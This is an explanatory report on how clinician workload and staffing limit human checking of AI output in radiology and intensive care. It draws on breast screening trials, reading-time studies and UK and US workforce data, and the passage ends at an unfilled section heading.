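# Workload and staffing limits on clinician oversight of AI in radiology and critical care

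## How clinicians and AI share the work in reading rooms and intensive care

Clinician oversight of medical AI means that a doctor or nurse checks the software's output before it affects a patient's care. Some of this software looks for disease on medical images, and some monitors very sick patients' measurements for signs that they are getting worse. Hospitals usually adopt either kind on the understanding that a qualified person stays responsible for the result, so someone on staff has to find time to check it.

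Clinicians share work with AI mostly in radiology, the specialty of medical imaging. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Critical care, the treatment of patients with life-threatening illness, seems to be at an earlier stage. In a 2026 notice from the British Association of Critical Care Nurses, *Identifying and exploring priority areas for the development and application*, researchers were still asking intensive care staff which everyday problems AI might help with.

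### A radiologist's day

A radiologist works mainly from a worklist, an on-screen queue of scans that other staff have already taken. For each case, the radiologist reads the referring doctor's request, pulls up any older scans for comparison and goes through the new images, which can number in the hundreds for a CT scan (a stack of X-ray cross-sections). Most radiologists then dictate a report, correct the text produced by speech-recognition software and sign it. In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) divided the process from ordering a scan to following up the patient into nine stages. They found that AI research focuses mostly on interpreting and reporting images, with much less attention to ordering, billing and scheduling.

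Radiologists spend only about half their working time reading scans. Some spend part of the week on procedures, such as draining an abscess with an image-guided needle. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every UK radiology department responded, estimates that consultants (fully trained senior specialists) spend 48% of their time on reporting, with a trainee sitting in for about a third of that. Meetings at which several specialties discuss their patients take another 16%, or 6.4 hours a week, up from about 4 hours in 2015. Advising other doctors and vetting scan requests take 10%. These are estimated averages, and the College warns that workloads vary a great deal. On a 40-hour week, they leave about 19 hours for reading scans, so a plan that assumes a radiologist can check AI output all day overestimates the available time by about a factor of two.

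### An intensive care shift

NHS Ayrshire & Arran (2025), a Scottish health board, describes critical care units as caring for the sickest patients in the health system. They provide level 2 (high dependency) care and level 3 (intensive) care, which often involves a ventilator. Monitors at each bed show heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sound an alarm when a value crosses a set limit. The bedside nurse watches them while giving drugs, taking blood, turning the patient and keeping records. When a doctor wants to see a patient's lungs or check where the tip of a breathing tube is, a radiographer wheels an X-ray machine to the bed. The image then joins a radiologist's worklist, so intensive care and the reading room share some staff.

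The Intensive Care Society's *Guidelines for the Provision of Intensive Care Services*, in their third edition (2026), set minimum staffing for the UK:

- one registered nurse for each level 3 patient, and one for every two level 2 patients;
- a shift leader at all hours who has no patient of their own, plus one more unassigned nurse for each ten beds beyond the first ten;
- in the daytime, one consultant in intensive care medicine (an intensivist) for every 8 to 12 patients, with two ward rounds a day;
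- day and night, one other doctor or advanced practitioner on site for every eight patients.

At night the consultant may be at home, provided they can arrive within 30 minutes, and the guidelines set no patient-to-consultant ratio for those hours. An AI warning at three in the morning will therefore usually go to a nurse or a more junior doctor.

The Intensive Care Society supports its daytime ratio with a study of UK units by Gershengorn and colleagues, which found the lowest mortality at about 7.5 patients per intensivist. Mortality was higher with more patients per doctor, up to 12, then levelled off. It was also higher with fewer patients per doctor, which workload can hardly explain. Units with very few patients per intensivist probably differ in other ways, so 7.5 is a rough guide to how many patients one doctor can handle.

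Intensive care clinicians are busy even without AI. According to the Intensive Care Society's *Our view on the NHS 10 Year Workforce Plan* (2025), a single patient may need over 200 decisions by clinicians in a day. This figure is best treated as rough, because the Society argues for more investment in the same document.

### Two assessments of the same patient

In co-reading, a clinician and an AI system both assess the same image or patient data, and the clinician is responsible for the result. In a reading room, the software might outline a suspicious spot, give the scan a score or move it up the worklist. Arrangements differ in who looks first and how many people look. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists found that 58% of departments used AI to support image interpretation and 26% used it to help prioritise scans.

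The argument for keeping both assessments is that people and software miss different things. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of a program that finds 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans and radiologists who find 90%. The radiologists would still catch some of the 5% that the program misses. But they would have to spot the few errors among outputs that are nearly all correct, usually without any explanation of how the program reached them.

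Checking AI results takes effort. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI was some help with stroke scans but slowed reporting, because its results needed checking, were often wrong, and then needed explaining in the report. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, made a similar point to Issue Number One, a student publication, in 2026: "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI." These are two people's impressions, not measurements, but they do show where the extra work comes from, since radiologists have to read the AI's opinion as well as the scan.

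In critical care, the counterpart of co-reading is a program that takes in data from the monitors and the patient's record and warns staff when it calculates that something is going wrong, such as an infection turning into sepsis. A nurse or doctor then checks the patient and the chart and decides whether to act. The clinician is just as responsible as in the reading room, but warnings interrupt intensive care staff during other work, whereas radiologists open each case when they are ready. The program also reassesses the same patient repeatedly.

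### How often a flag is right

The amount of checking an AI system creates depends on its accuracy and on how common the disease is. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the disease that the AI flags. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the disease that it does not flag. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that have the disease. *Alert precision*, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct.

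Take an invented program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it 1,000 scans at a prevalence of 1%:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| AI does not flag the scan | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The program finds nine of the ten sick patients. But only 9 of its 108 flags are correct, an alert precision of about 8%, so a clinician who checks them will dismiss eleven false flags for each correct one. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the same program would produce 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, raising precision to 50%. Knowable Magazine explains that any test for an uncommon disease is given to many people who do not have it, and each of them is another chance for a false alarm. A hospital cannot work out how many false alarms its staff will face if it knows only a product's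 sensitivity and specificity.

One of the 892 scans that the AI did not flag belongs to a sick patient. A clinician who reads only the 108 flagged scans will miss that patient, while one who reads all 1,000 has a chance of finding them. "A human checks the AI" can describe either policy, but in this example the second requires reading about nine times as many scans.

### Reading time and turnaround time

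People often say that AI saves time in radiology without specifying whose time. *Reading time* is how long a clinician spends interpreting and reporting one case. *Turnaround time* runs from the end of the scan until the report is ready, including the wait in the queue. If a scan ends at 2:00, a radiologist opens it at 2:50, and the report is ready at 3:00, the reading time is 10 minutes and the turnaround time is an hour.

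AI can shorten the wait for urgent scan results without giving radiologists more time to read scans. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review article, describes a hospital that used AI to move CT scans with suspected blood clots in the lungs up the worklist. For scans that did show a clot, the average turnaround time fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. This is good for those patients, but it does not necessarily give radiologists more time, because reordering a queue does not shorten it and other scans have to wait longer. The same review covers a simulation in which AI cut the average turnaround for chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest waits could grow unless the system had safeguards.

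The gap between the two measures can be very large. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that over a million imaging studies in 2024/25 missed a 28-day reporting target. No scan takes 28 days to read, so these studies were waiting for a reader.

### How many people there are to check

UK radiologists are falling further behind demand. Imaging in England grew by 5.9% in the year to 2024/25, and the complex scans that radiologists report almost entirely themselves, mainly CT and MRI, grew by 9%. The number of consultant radiologists in the UK rose by 4.3% from 2024 to 2025. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the shortage at 2,313 full-time posts, or 32% of the consultants needed, and expects it to reach 40% by 2030. In small acute hospitals, the shortage is already 43%. The College campaigns for more radiologists and has changed its method over the years, so the exact percentage and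 its rise from 29% the year before are open to argument, but the growth rates are harder to dispute. Departments already pay for overtime and send scans to outside companies to cover the gap, because their own staff report only 62% of CT scans within contracted hours.

AI has not closed the gap so far. Three-quarters of UK departments now use it for some purpose, but nearly three-quarters of those using it to help interpret images told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload.

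Projections for the United States are less alarming. *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025), from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), lists 39,980 active radiologists, of whom 33,776 care for patients. The American College of Radiology (ACR) cites an HRSA projection that supply will meet 90% of demand in 2038. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, from an institute linked to the ACR, projects about 26% more radiologists in 2055 than in 2023 if the number of training posts stays flat, and about 40% more if it grows. If radiologists keep leaving at the rate seen since the pandemic, the ACR puts growth from today at 20.9%, compared with increases of 17% in MRI scans and 25% in CT scans. On those figures, the shortage would stay roughly the same.

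Thirty-year projections of the radiology workforce and imaging demand deserve some suspicion. The share of US radiologists who leave each year more than doubled between 2014 and 2022, from 1.1% to 2.5%. The imaging forecast is no more certain. In *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, Christensen, Drake and colleagues based it on population forecasts and insurance claims for 2018 to 2022. England's complex imaging grew by 9% in a single year, more than a third of the growth the American forecast predicts for CT over three decades. The two health systems are very different, but future demand clearly depends a lot on how many scans each patient will get.

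Workforce figures for intensive care are more limited and harder to interpret. *Which specialties will be hit hardest by the physician shortage?* (Advisory Board, 2026) reports that HRSA projects a US shortage of 141,160 physicians in 2038 but a 12% surplus in critical care and pulmonology (lung medicine). That surplus may not mean more doctors in intensive care units, because HRSA (2025) models the two specialties as one group. It does so because many doctors list both, so the total includes people who spend much of their week in lung clinics. Across all specialties, HRSA expects supply to meet 95% of demand in metropolitan areas and 42% elsewhere.

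Nurses, who see most warnings first, are in shorter supply. Hatfield (2026) reports a projected US shortage of about 8% of registered nurses in 2026, or some 263,870 people, across all nursing and not just intensive care. In the UK, the Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine estimates there are about 2,300 intensive care consultants. Most also practise a second specialty, so they amount to fewer than 1,150 full-time posts.

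A hospital can run an AI program on twice as many scans, or have it reassess every patient twice as often, by paying for more computing. This does not add radiologists or intensive care nurses, who spend much of the day on other work. If every AI output needs a skilled check, the number that can be checked depends on how much time these clinicians have for checking.

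## How many human reads each arrangement needs

Breast screening is the easiest place to count how many human reads an AI system needs. In most European programmes, two people already read every mammogram, and the programme's database records both opinions. Researchers can therefore compare the human workload with and without AI across hundreds of thousands of women.

In double reading, two readers each decide whether a woman can wait for her next routine screen or needs further tests. If neither finds anything suspicious, she gets a normal result. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, also called consensus, where one or more readers look again and make the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers find suspicious. A woman recalled for further tests attends a clinic for more images, an ultrasound and perhaps a biopsy.

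Radiologists, who are doctors, and radiographers, who are not, make up 94% of readers in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme, according to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*. Radiographers normally take the images, and those who also interpret them have advanced training, typically to master's level. Arbitration can require more senior staff. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* that some UK services have radiographers do screening reads but not arbitrations.

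### Counting the work

A short formula covers all the arrangements:

**human work = N × (r + a × k)**

Here N is the number of examinations, r is the number of first-line human reads per examination, a is the share of examinations that go to arbitration, and k is the total staff time for one arbitration divided by the time for one ordinary read. If an ordinary read takes one minute and an arbitration takes two people two minutes each, k is 4.

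With two readers, an arbitration rate of 5% and a k of 4, 10,000 mammograms require 10,000 × (2 + 0.05 × 4) = 22,000 reads. If AI replaces one reader and arbitration stays at 5%, the total falls to 12,000. If arbitration rises to 15% because the AI and the remaining reader often disagree, the total is 16,000, so the extra arbitration offsets 4,000 of the 10,000 reads saved.

### Marks during the read and checks after it

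In the simplest arrangement, the software outlines suspicious areas or displays a score while the reader works. The programme needs the same qualified readers as before and r does not change, but readers now also have to judge which marks to ignore. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about 1.03 million examinations. Two used marks this way, and neither reduced the number of reads. Readers may have found more cancers, with a pooled estimate of 31% more and an uncertainty range from 10% fewer to 91% more.

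AI can also check a reader's decision afterwards, as the "safety net" in the German PRAIM study did. A radiologist first read the mammogram without AI marks. If the radiologist judged it normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the location of the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, or fewer than 1%. They accepted it for 1,077 women, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 alerts.

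Two radiologists read every mammogram in PRAIM, which was not designed to reduce the number of readers. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Each of the 119 radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use the AI-supported viewer, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it. The software tagged 57% of all examinations as normal. Radiologists still read these, but faster than the rest.

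After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were slightly lower, at 37.4 per 1,000 women against 38.3, and consensus meetings were nearly the same, at 112.7 against 111.1. Because r stayed at 2 and a at about 11%, AI saved no reads.

The cancer result is encouraging but less certain than one from a randomised trial. Radiologists used the AI viewer more often for examinations that the software had tagged as normal, and Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for that. Their team also included staff of Vara, which makes the software.

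Adding AI as a third reader increases human work. In *ScreenTrustCAD*, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, any examination above a set AI risk score went to consensus, even if neither radiologist had flagged it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Sossavi and colleagues report that first-line reads did not change and consensus cases rose by 38%. Detection rose from 4.50 to 4.84 cancers per 1,000 women.

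*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled 100,000 women invited to screening in the UK. It found that using two human readers plus AI gave the largest health gain per woman but was not cost-effective. Replacing one human reader with AI was cost-effective compared with standard screening.

### Replacing one of two readers

When AI replaces one of two readers, one qualified person reads each mammogram and the software assesses it separately. If they agree, that usually decides the case; otherwise it goes to human arbitration. A second person is also needed to read examinations that the software cannot process.

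An early large test came from Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*. They took 275,900 mammograms from the UK and Hungary, dating from 2009 to 2019, and combined the first reader's recorded opinion with the output of a program called Mia. Arbitration would have risen from 3.3% to 12.3% of examinations. What that does to the workload depends on k:

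| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change in human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-line reads per examination (r) | 2 | 1 | |
| Arbitration rate (a) | 3.3% | 12.3% | |
| Work per examination if k = 1 | 2.033 reads | 1.123 reads | −44.8% |
| Work per examination if k = 4 | 2.132 reads | 1.492 reads | −30.0% |

Removing a reader saves one read per examination, but the extra arbitration adds work equal to 0.09 × k reads, where k is the work of one arbitration measured in reads. The saving would therefore disappear if an arbitration took as much work as about 11 reads. Sharma and colleagues assumed it would take at most four.

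Arbitration rose because the software raised too many false alarms. At the UK centres, first readers correctly passed about 95% to 97% of women without cancer, while the AI passed about 90%. Because almost all the women screened are healthy, a gap of a few percentage points sends many more cases to arbitration. In Hungary, the AI passed slightly more healthy women than the first readers did, and the estimated saving was larger, at 38% to 47%, compared with 24% to 43% in Leeds.

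The 2023 study could not show how arbitrators would respond to AI, because it used past decisions. If the AI disagreed with the first reader about a case that had never gone to arbitration, Sharma and colleagues used the second reader's opinion instead. The second reader had agreed with the first, so the AI was always overruled in these cases. The team included employees of Kheiron, which developed Mia.

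Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, filled this gap with new arbitrations. They selected 50,000 women from two NHS centres in London and combined the original first reader's decision with a Google AI system's. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases as their centres normally would. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

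Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall. Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as much reader time as a single read, so k is 5 in the table below.

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-line human reads | 46,038 → 23,019 | 45,166 → 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 → 2,158 | 2,558 → 3,125 |
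| Arbitration rate | 3.9% → 9.4% | 11.3% → 13.8% |
| Total work in reads, with k = 5 | 50,493 → 33,809 | 57,956 → 38,208 |
| Change in total work | −33% | −34% |

Warren and colleagues report larger savings in reading time, 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2, because they calculate the work saved as a share of first-line reads alone. Centre 2 already did a lot of arbitration, so leaving arbitration out of the starting workload makes its saving look much bigger. With arbitration counted both before and after, the savings at the two centres are almost equal.

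The table also leaves out the 8.7% of women whose mammograms the software could not process, for instance because they had breast implants or more than four images. Two people would still have to read these mammograms. Kelly and colleagues included such cases in their companion study of five UK services. Total work there fell by 32%, from the equivalent of 288,616 reads to 195,983, again with k at 5. An evaluation in Scotland produced a similar estimate of more than 30%, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), though that article is sponsored content.

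An overall workload saving of about a third may not help the staff who have the least time. In the five services, first-line reads fell by 46% while arbitrations rose by 60%. Where radiographers do much of the first-line reading but only radiologists arbitrate, AI could reduce radiographers' workload while adding to radiologists'.

The extra arbitration did not lead to earlier diagnosis in the London study either. Before arbitration, the reader and AI together flagged 32% of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result, while two human readers flagged 15%. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. The arbitrators rejected most of the AI's correct warnings about these hard cases, along with a much larger number of false ones. Overall accuracy with AI was no worse than with two human readers, within the study's 5% margin, so arbitration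 prevented unnecessary recalls as usual. But most of that work was clearing women who did not have cancer, who accounted for 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrated cases.

### Why the arbitration rate varies so much

In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the change in arbitration across all arrangements ranged from a 29% fall to a 305% rise. Some of the falls come from systems that leave low-risk cases without any human read. But even when AI replaced one of two readers and people arbitrated disagreements, the change ranged from a 21% fall in *ScreenTrustCAD* to the 305% rise in an Australian simulation.

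Arbitration rose from roughly 5% of examinations to 20%. If each arbitration took as much work as five first-line reads (k = 5), removing half the first-line reads would cut total human work by only about 11%. In the Australian study, arbitration rose by 113% when the AI threshold was stricter.

Percentage rises in arbitrations can also mislead. Arbitrations rose by 142% at Warren and colleagues' centre 1 and by 22% at centre 2, yet both centres saved about a third of their work. A manager also needs to know the starting rate and how much work each arbitration takes.

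Much of the variation comes from the AI's threshold, the score above which the software flags a mammogram. A lower threshold catches more cancers but sends more healthy women to arbitration. Kelly and colleagues found the threshold hard to set when they ran Google's system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. They had chosen the thresholds using mammograms from around 2016. In 2023, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team made the thresholds stricter, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. In live use, both services would have had to find arbitrators at short notice for those first two weeks. Extra arbitration capacity seems a sensible precaution when launching such a system.

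Which reader the AI replaces affects cancer detection more than workload. RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* describes a Danish simulation with more than 249,000 mammograms, in which replacing the first reader cut reading by 48.8% and replacing the second cut it by 48.7%. Replacing the first reader maintained detection, but replacing the second reduced sensitivity by 1.5%.

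### Using a risk score to choose between one reader and two

The strongest evidence that AI can safely reduce human reads comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national screening programme. At least one radiologist still read every woman's mammogram, and AI only determined whether a second one did.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Roughly a tenth of examinations were meant to fall at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were to switch on these marks only at the end of their read. They were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was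 an obvious false alarm. Two radiologists met to decide difficult cases.

The trial randomised 105,934 women. Radiologists made 109,692 readings in the control group and 61,248 in the AI group, a reduction of 44.2%. That is 2.07 readings per woman without AI and 1.15 with it. (The surplus over two in the control group is about what one would expect if the total includes both radiologists at each consensus meeting.)

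ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* gives almost the same rate of consensus meetings with AI (3.8%) as without it (3.7%). This is probably because the AI score did not count as a vote. After a high score, another radiologist read the case, but it went to consensus only if a radiologist asked for it. The saving therefore hardly depends on k, and it stays above 40% even if a consensus meeting takes as much work as five reads.

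Hernström and colleagues report that, despite fewer reads, 338 cancers were found in the AI group, compared with 262 in the control group (6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women). The AI group also had more recalls (1,110 compared with 1,027), but that difference could be due to chance, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups.

Detecting more cancers at screening is not quite enough to show that a programme is safe, because some of them might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test of what readers missed. In the trial's latest results, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The result met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but it does not prove that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

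Of MASAI's 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and 11 read over 5,000 a year. All the mammograms came from one model of machine. A programme with less experienced readers may not get the same results if nine-tenths of its mammograms are each read by only one of them.

These savings are also unlikely to carry over to most other imaging. They come from reducing two human reads towards one, but scans outside breast screening normally get only one, as do mammograms in the United States, usually. For scans with a single reader, AI can reduce the number of reads only if some cases get no human read. Intensive care has no routine second reader to remove either, so the formula gives no reason to expect a similar saving there.

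### From reads to staff

Halving the number of reads saves less time than it might seem, because a mammogram takes very little time to read. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, calculated the effect for Norway's 16 breast centres. In 2024, 95 radiologists there shared 70.7 full-time positions, and the centres screened 247,122 women.

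Hovda and colleagues allowed one minute per read. At that rate, two reads for every woman take about 8,240 hours a year, or 1,177 seven-hour days. They counted 180 working days in a staff-year, to leave room for teaching, meetings and sickness, so double reading takes 6.5 staff-years, or 9% of the radiologists' total working time. If AI replaced one reader for every mammogram, screen reading would take about 3.3 staff-years, or 4.5% of working time. This would save the equivalent of 3.3 of the 70.7 positions, or about 19 minutes of each radiologist's seven-hour day.

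Even this estimate is probably too high. Hovda and colleagues excluded reads of more than 10 minutes, which they attributed to interruptions, and found that the remaining reads took 41 seconds on average, with a median of 25. They rounded up because radiologists also do some of the work outside the recorded time. At 30 seconds per read and 200 working days a year, double reading for the whole country would take about 3 staff-years, of which AI could save only half.

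Arbitration appears to take more radiologist time in Norway than in the British studies. Hovda and colleagues allowed five minutes for each consensus discussion, with an average of 2.5 radiologists present, which makes 12.5 minutes of work, or a k of 12.5. Recorded discussions were shorter, averaging 2 minutes 12 seconds, but still imply a k of about 8. With a k of 8, the rise in arbitration that Sharma and colleagues estimated would leave a saving of only about 12%, and with a k of 12.5 there would be no saving. Norwegian consensus meetings may not resemble British arbitration, and no study seems to have settled what k should be, so any hospital planning to replace a reader would do well to time its own arbitration.

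Recalls can take even more time, and the formula leaves them out. Hovda and colleagues allowed an hour of a radiologist's time to assess each recalled woman, the same time as 60 reads. At Norway's recall rate of 3.2%, these assessments take 6.2 staff-years, nearly as much as all the screen reading. If AI raised the recall rate to 5.5%, they would take 10.8 staff-years, and the extra 4.6 would exceed the 3.3 saved on reading. On the same assumptions, AI would stop saving staff time at a recall rate of about 4.9%.

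The large studies of AI in live screening give little reason to expect the recall rate to rise to 5.5%, though that figure is useful as a stress test. In MASAI, the recall rate was 2.1% with AI and 1.9% without. A difference of that size would add about 0.3 staff-years to Norway's workload. In PRAIM, recalls fell slightly. If AI helped Norway reduce recalls to 2.0%, it would free more than two staff-years, so a programme might save almost as much staff time by reducing recalls as by removing a reader.

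The national total also hides large differences between centres. The table shows five of the 16, with Hovda and colleagues' letters for them:

| Centre | Radiologist positions | Women screened in 2024 | Days a year spent on screen reading | Share of radiologists' time | Days saved if AI replaces one reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.0 | 5,635 | 27 | 15% | about 14 |
| K | 2.0 | 15,935 | 76 | 21% | 38 |
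| A | 7.0 | 24,580 | 117 | 9% | about 59 |
| I | 10.0 | 20,598 | 98 | 5% | 49 |
| P | 10.3 | 24,857 | 118 | 6% | 59 |

Centre K would gain the most for its size, because its two positions cover more than three-quarters as many women as the ten at centre I. But no centre would save even half a position. Radiologists could spend the few hours saved each week on clinics or a backlog, but the savings would rarely let a centre leave a post empty. Hovda and colleagues add that local testing and continuing quality checks on the AI would take some time from radiologists, physicists and IT staff.

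For the smallest centres, having enough radiologists available may matter more than the hours saved. Centre D has one full-time position, although several part-time radiologists may share it. With AI as the second reader, one radiologist could do all of the centre's first-line reading. A consensus meeting would still need at least two, so if only one is on duty, the other would have to come from elsewhere.

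## Why time savings level off as daily volume rises

When one radiologist must still read each scan, AI can save time only by shortening that read or speeding up other parts of the job. A few minutes saved per scan add up as the number of scans grows, but only until the radiologist runs out of reading time, and the saving is below average in many cases.

### Which cases get faster

Radiologists at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam use software that finds and measures lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers, on chest CT scans. According to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*, researchers there compared 19,190 scans from the year before the software was introduced with 20,133 from the year after. The median time from opening a scan to signing its report fell 14.6%, from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes.

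Hall (2026), in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*, reports that chest specialists became 25% faster with the software and general radiologists only 2.6%. Reporting time fell from 22 to 17.8 minutes for chest cancer clinic scans but rose 7.1% for emergency department scans. The Erasmus team suggests that the software helps most when the referring doctor is asking about nodules. Emergency doctors are more often worried about something like a blood clot or an injury, so the nodule marks probably just add to the radiologist's work.

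The times come from computer logs, which keep running when a radiologist answers the phone. The researchers also did not compare how complex the scans were in the two years. They estimate that the software saves the hospital about half of a full-time radiologist's working time. That is plausible, since saving 3.1 minutes on each of 20,000 scans saves about 1,030 hours, roughly half of a 2,000-hour working year.

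Software that drafts the report could help with a wider range of scans, because every scan needs a report. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, tested this in a group of 12 US hospitals. Within seconds of an X-ray, a program wrote a draft for the radiologist to check and edit. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, across 11,980 reports written with drafts and the same number written before. Radiologists who did not use the drafts did not get faster over the same period. Colleagues who reviewed a sample without knowing which reports had started as AI drafts rated both kinds about equally accurate.

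The radiologists saved this time even though they rewrote much of the text. Their edits amounted to 31% of the words in the draft for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays. The size of the saving is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 8 to 51 seconds per report. Huang and colleagues did not randomly assign radiologists to use the drafts, and only a limited group had access to them.

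Huang and colleagues estimate that the same X-rays would need 67 radiologist shifts instead of 79. This assumes that a shift is eight hours spent only on reporting X-rays. Their figures per report imply about 98 hours saved, which is consistent with 12 fewer shifts, but they also give a total of just over 63 hours, which is too few.

In both projects, the average includes both quick and slow cases. Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists in PRAIM, the German breast screening study, spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on untagged ones and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net alert. They could time only the AI group, so these figures do not show that the tags made anyone faster. Normal mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway.

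A better test comes from a South Korean hospital, where Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists as they read 18,680 chest X-rays. The radiologists could see the AI results for two months and worked without them for another two.

| Average reading time | AI results hidden | AI results visible |
|---|---|---|
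| All chest X-rays | 14.8 s | 13.3 s |
| AI found nothing abnormal | 13.1 s | 10.8 s |
| AI found an abnormality | 18.4 s | 18.6 s |
| Patients in intensive care | 15.4 s | 16.3 s |

All of the time saved came from X-rays on which the AI found nothing. Shin and colleagues think that radiologists feel confident moving on when the AI finds nothing, but stop to judge whether a flag is right. On these figures, the AI would save an average of about 1.3 seconds per X-ray if it flagged 37% of them, as it did while its results were visible, but only 0.3 seconds if it flagged 80%. Intensive care patients are very sick and their X-rays often abnormal, so it is not surprising that AI saved no time on them. The slight slowdown in that group could be due to chance.

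The two periods differed somewhat. The AI flagged 44.5% of X-rays in the months when its results were hidden, and radiologists may have picked easier X-rays from the worklist once they could see the scores. Shin and colleagues also left out reads longer than 51 seconds, which would remove any case where a flag led to a long check.

*How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* describes a similar pattern with older detection software, which sped up the reading of normal cases and slightly slowed that of abnormal ones. But Shin and colleagues cite a study of routine health check-ups in which the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds with AI, and the normal X-rays were the ones that took longer.

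### When AI makes reading slower

In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists in Lausanne took longer to read scans with AI than without it. Each read the same 100 MRI scans of brain arteries twice, about 40 days apart, once with AI and once without. They were checking for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery wall, and a colleague timed them with a stopwatch. With AI, the junior radiologist's median reading time rose from 107 to 122 seconds and the senior's from 89 to 103. Neither found significantly more aneurysms with AI.

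Di Noto and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra image that the radiologists had to look at and to the program's false alarms, which averaged 1.62 per scan. Even if the false alarms caused the whole delay, each added only about nine seconds. The total, however, adds about 15% to a read of a minute and a half. The program was also less sensitive than either radiologist. It found 74% of the aneurysms, while the senior radiologist found 87% without help, so the radiologists could not safely skip any of their usual search.

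False alarms are also a common complaint among radiologists who use AI to look for bleeding in the brain. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists in a US network that reads head CT scans remotely. Only 7 (11%) said the tool had reduced their reading time, while 22 (34%) said the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. Brain imaging specialists were more likely to say this (52%) than the other radiologists (24%).

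The survey replies suggest why the tool saved so little time. Half of the radiologists trusted its result when it agreed with their own reading, but only 3% did when it disagreed. Radiologists who trust a result only when it matches their own still have to read the scan first. Some also said that the AI result arrived too late to be useful, or that false alarms led to extra consultations with colleagues. However, a survey cannot show how many minutes the alerts took, and annoyed radiologists may have been more likely to respond.

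*Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* (2021) raised similar concerns. The researchers judged how recent imaging research would affect radiologists' workload if hospitals adopted it. They expected 32 of 37 relevant AI applications to add work in a general hospital, mostly because someone would have to process and interpret more information. They made these predictions before Huang and colleagues tested their report-drafting software.

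### Do fast readers have less to gain?

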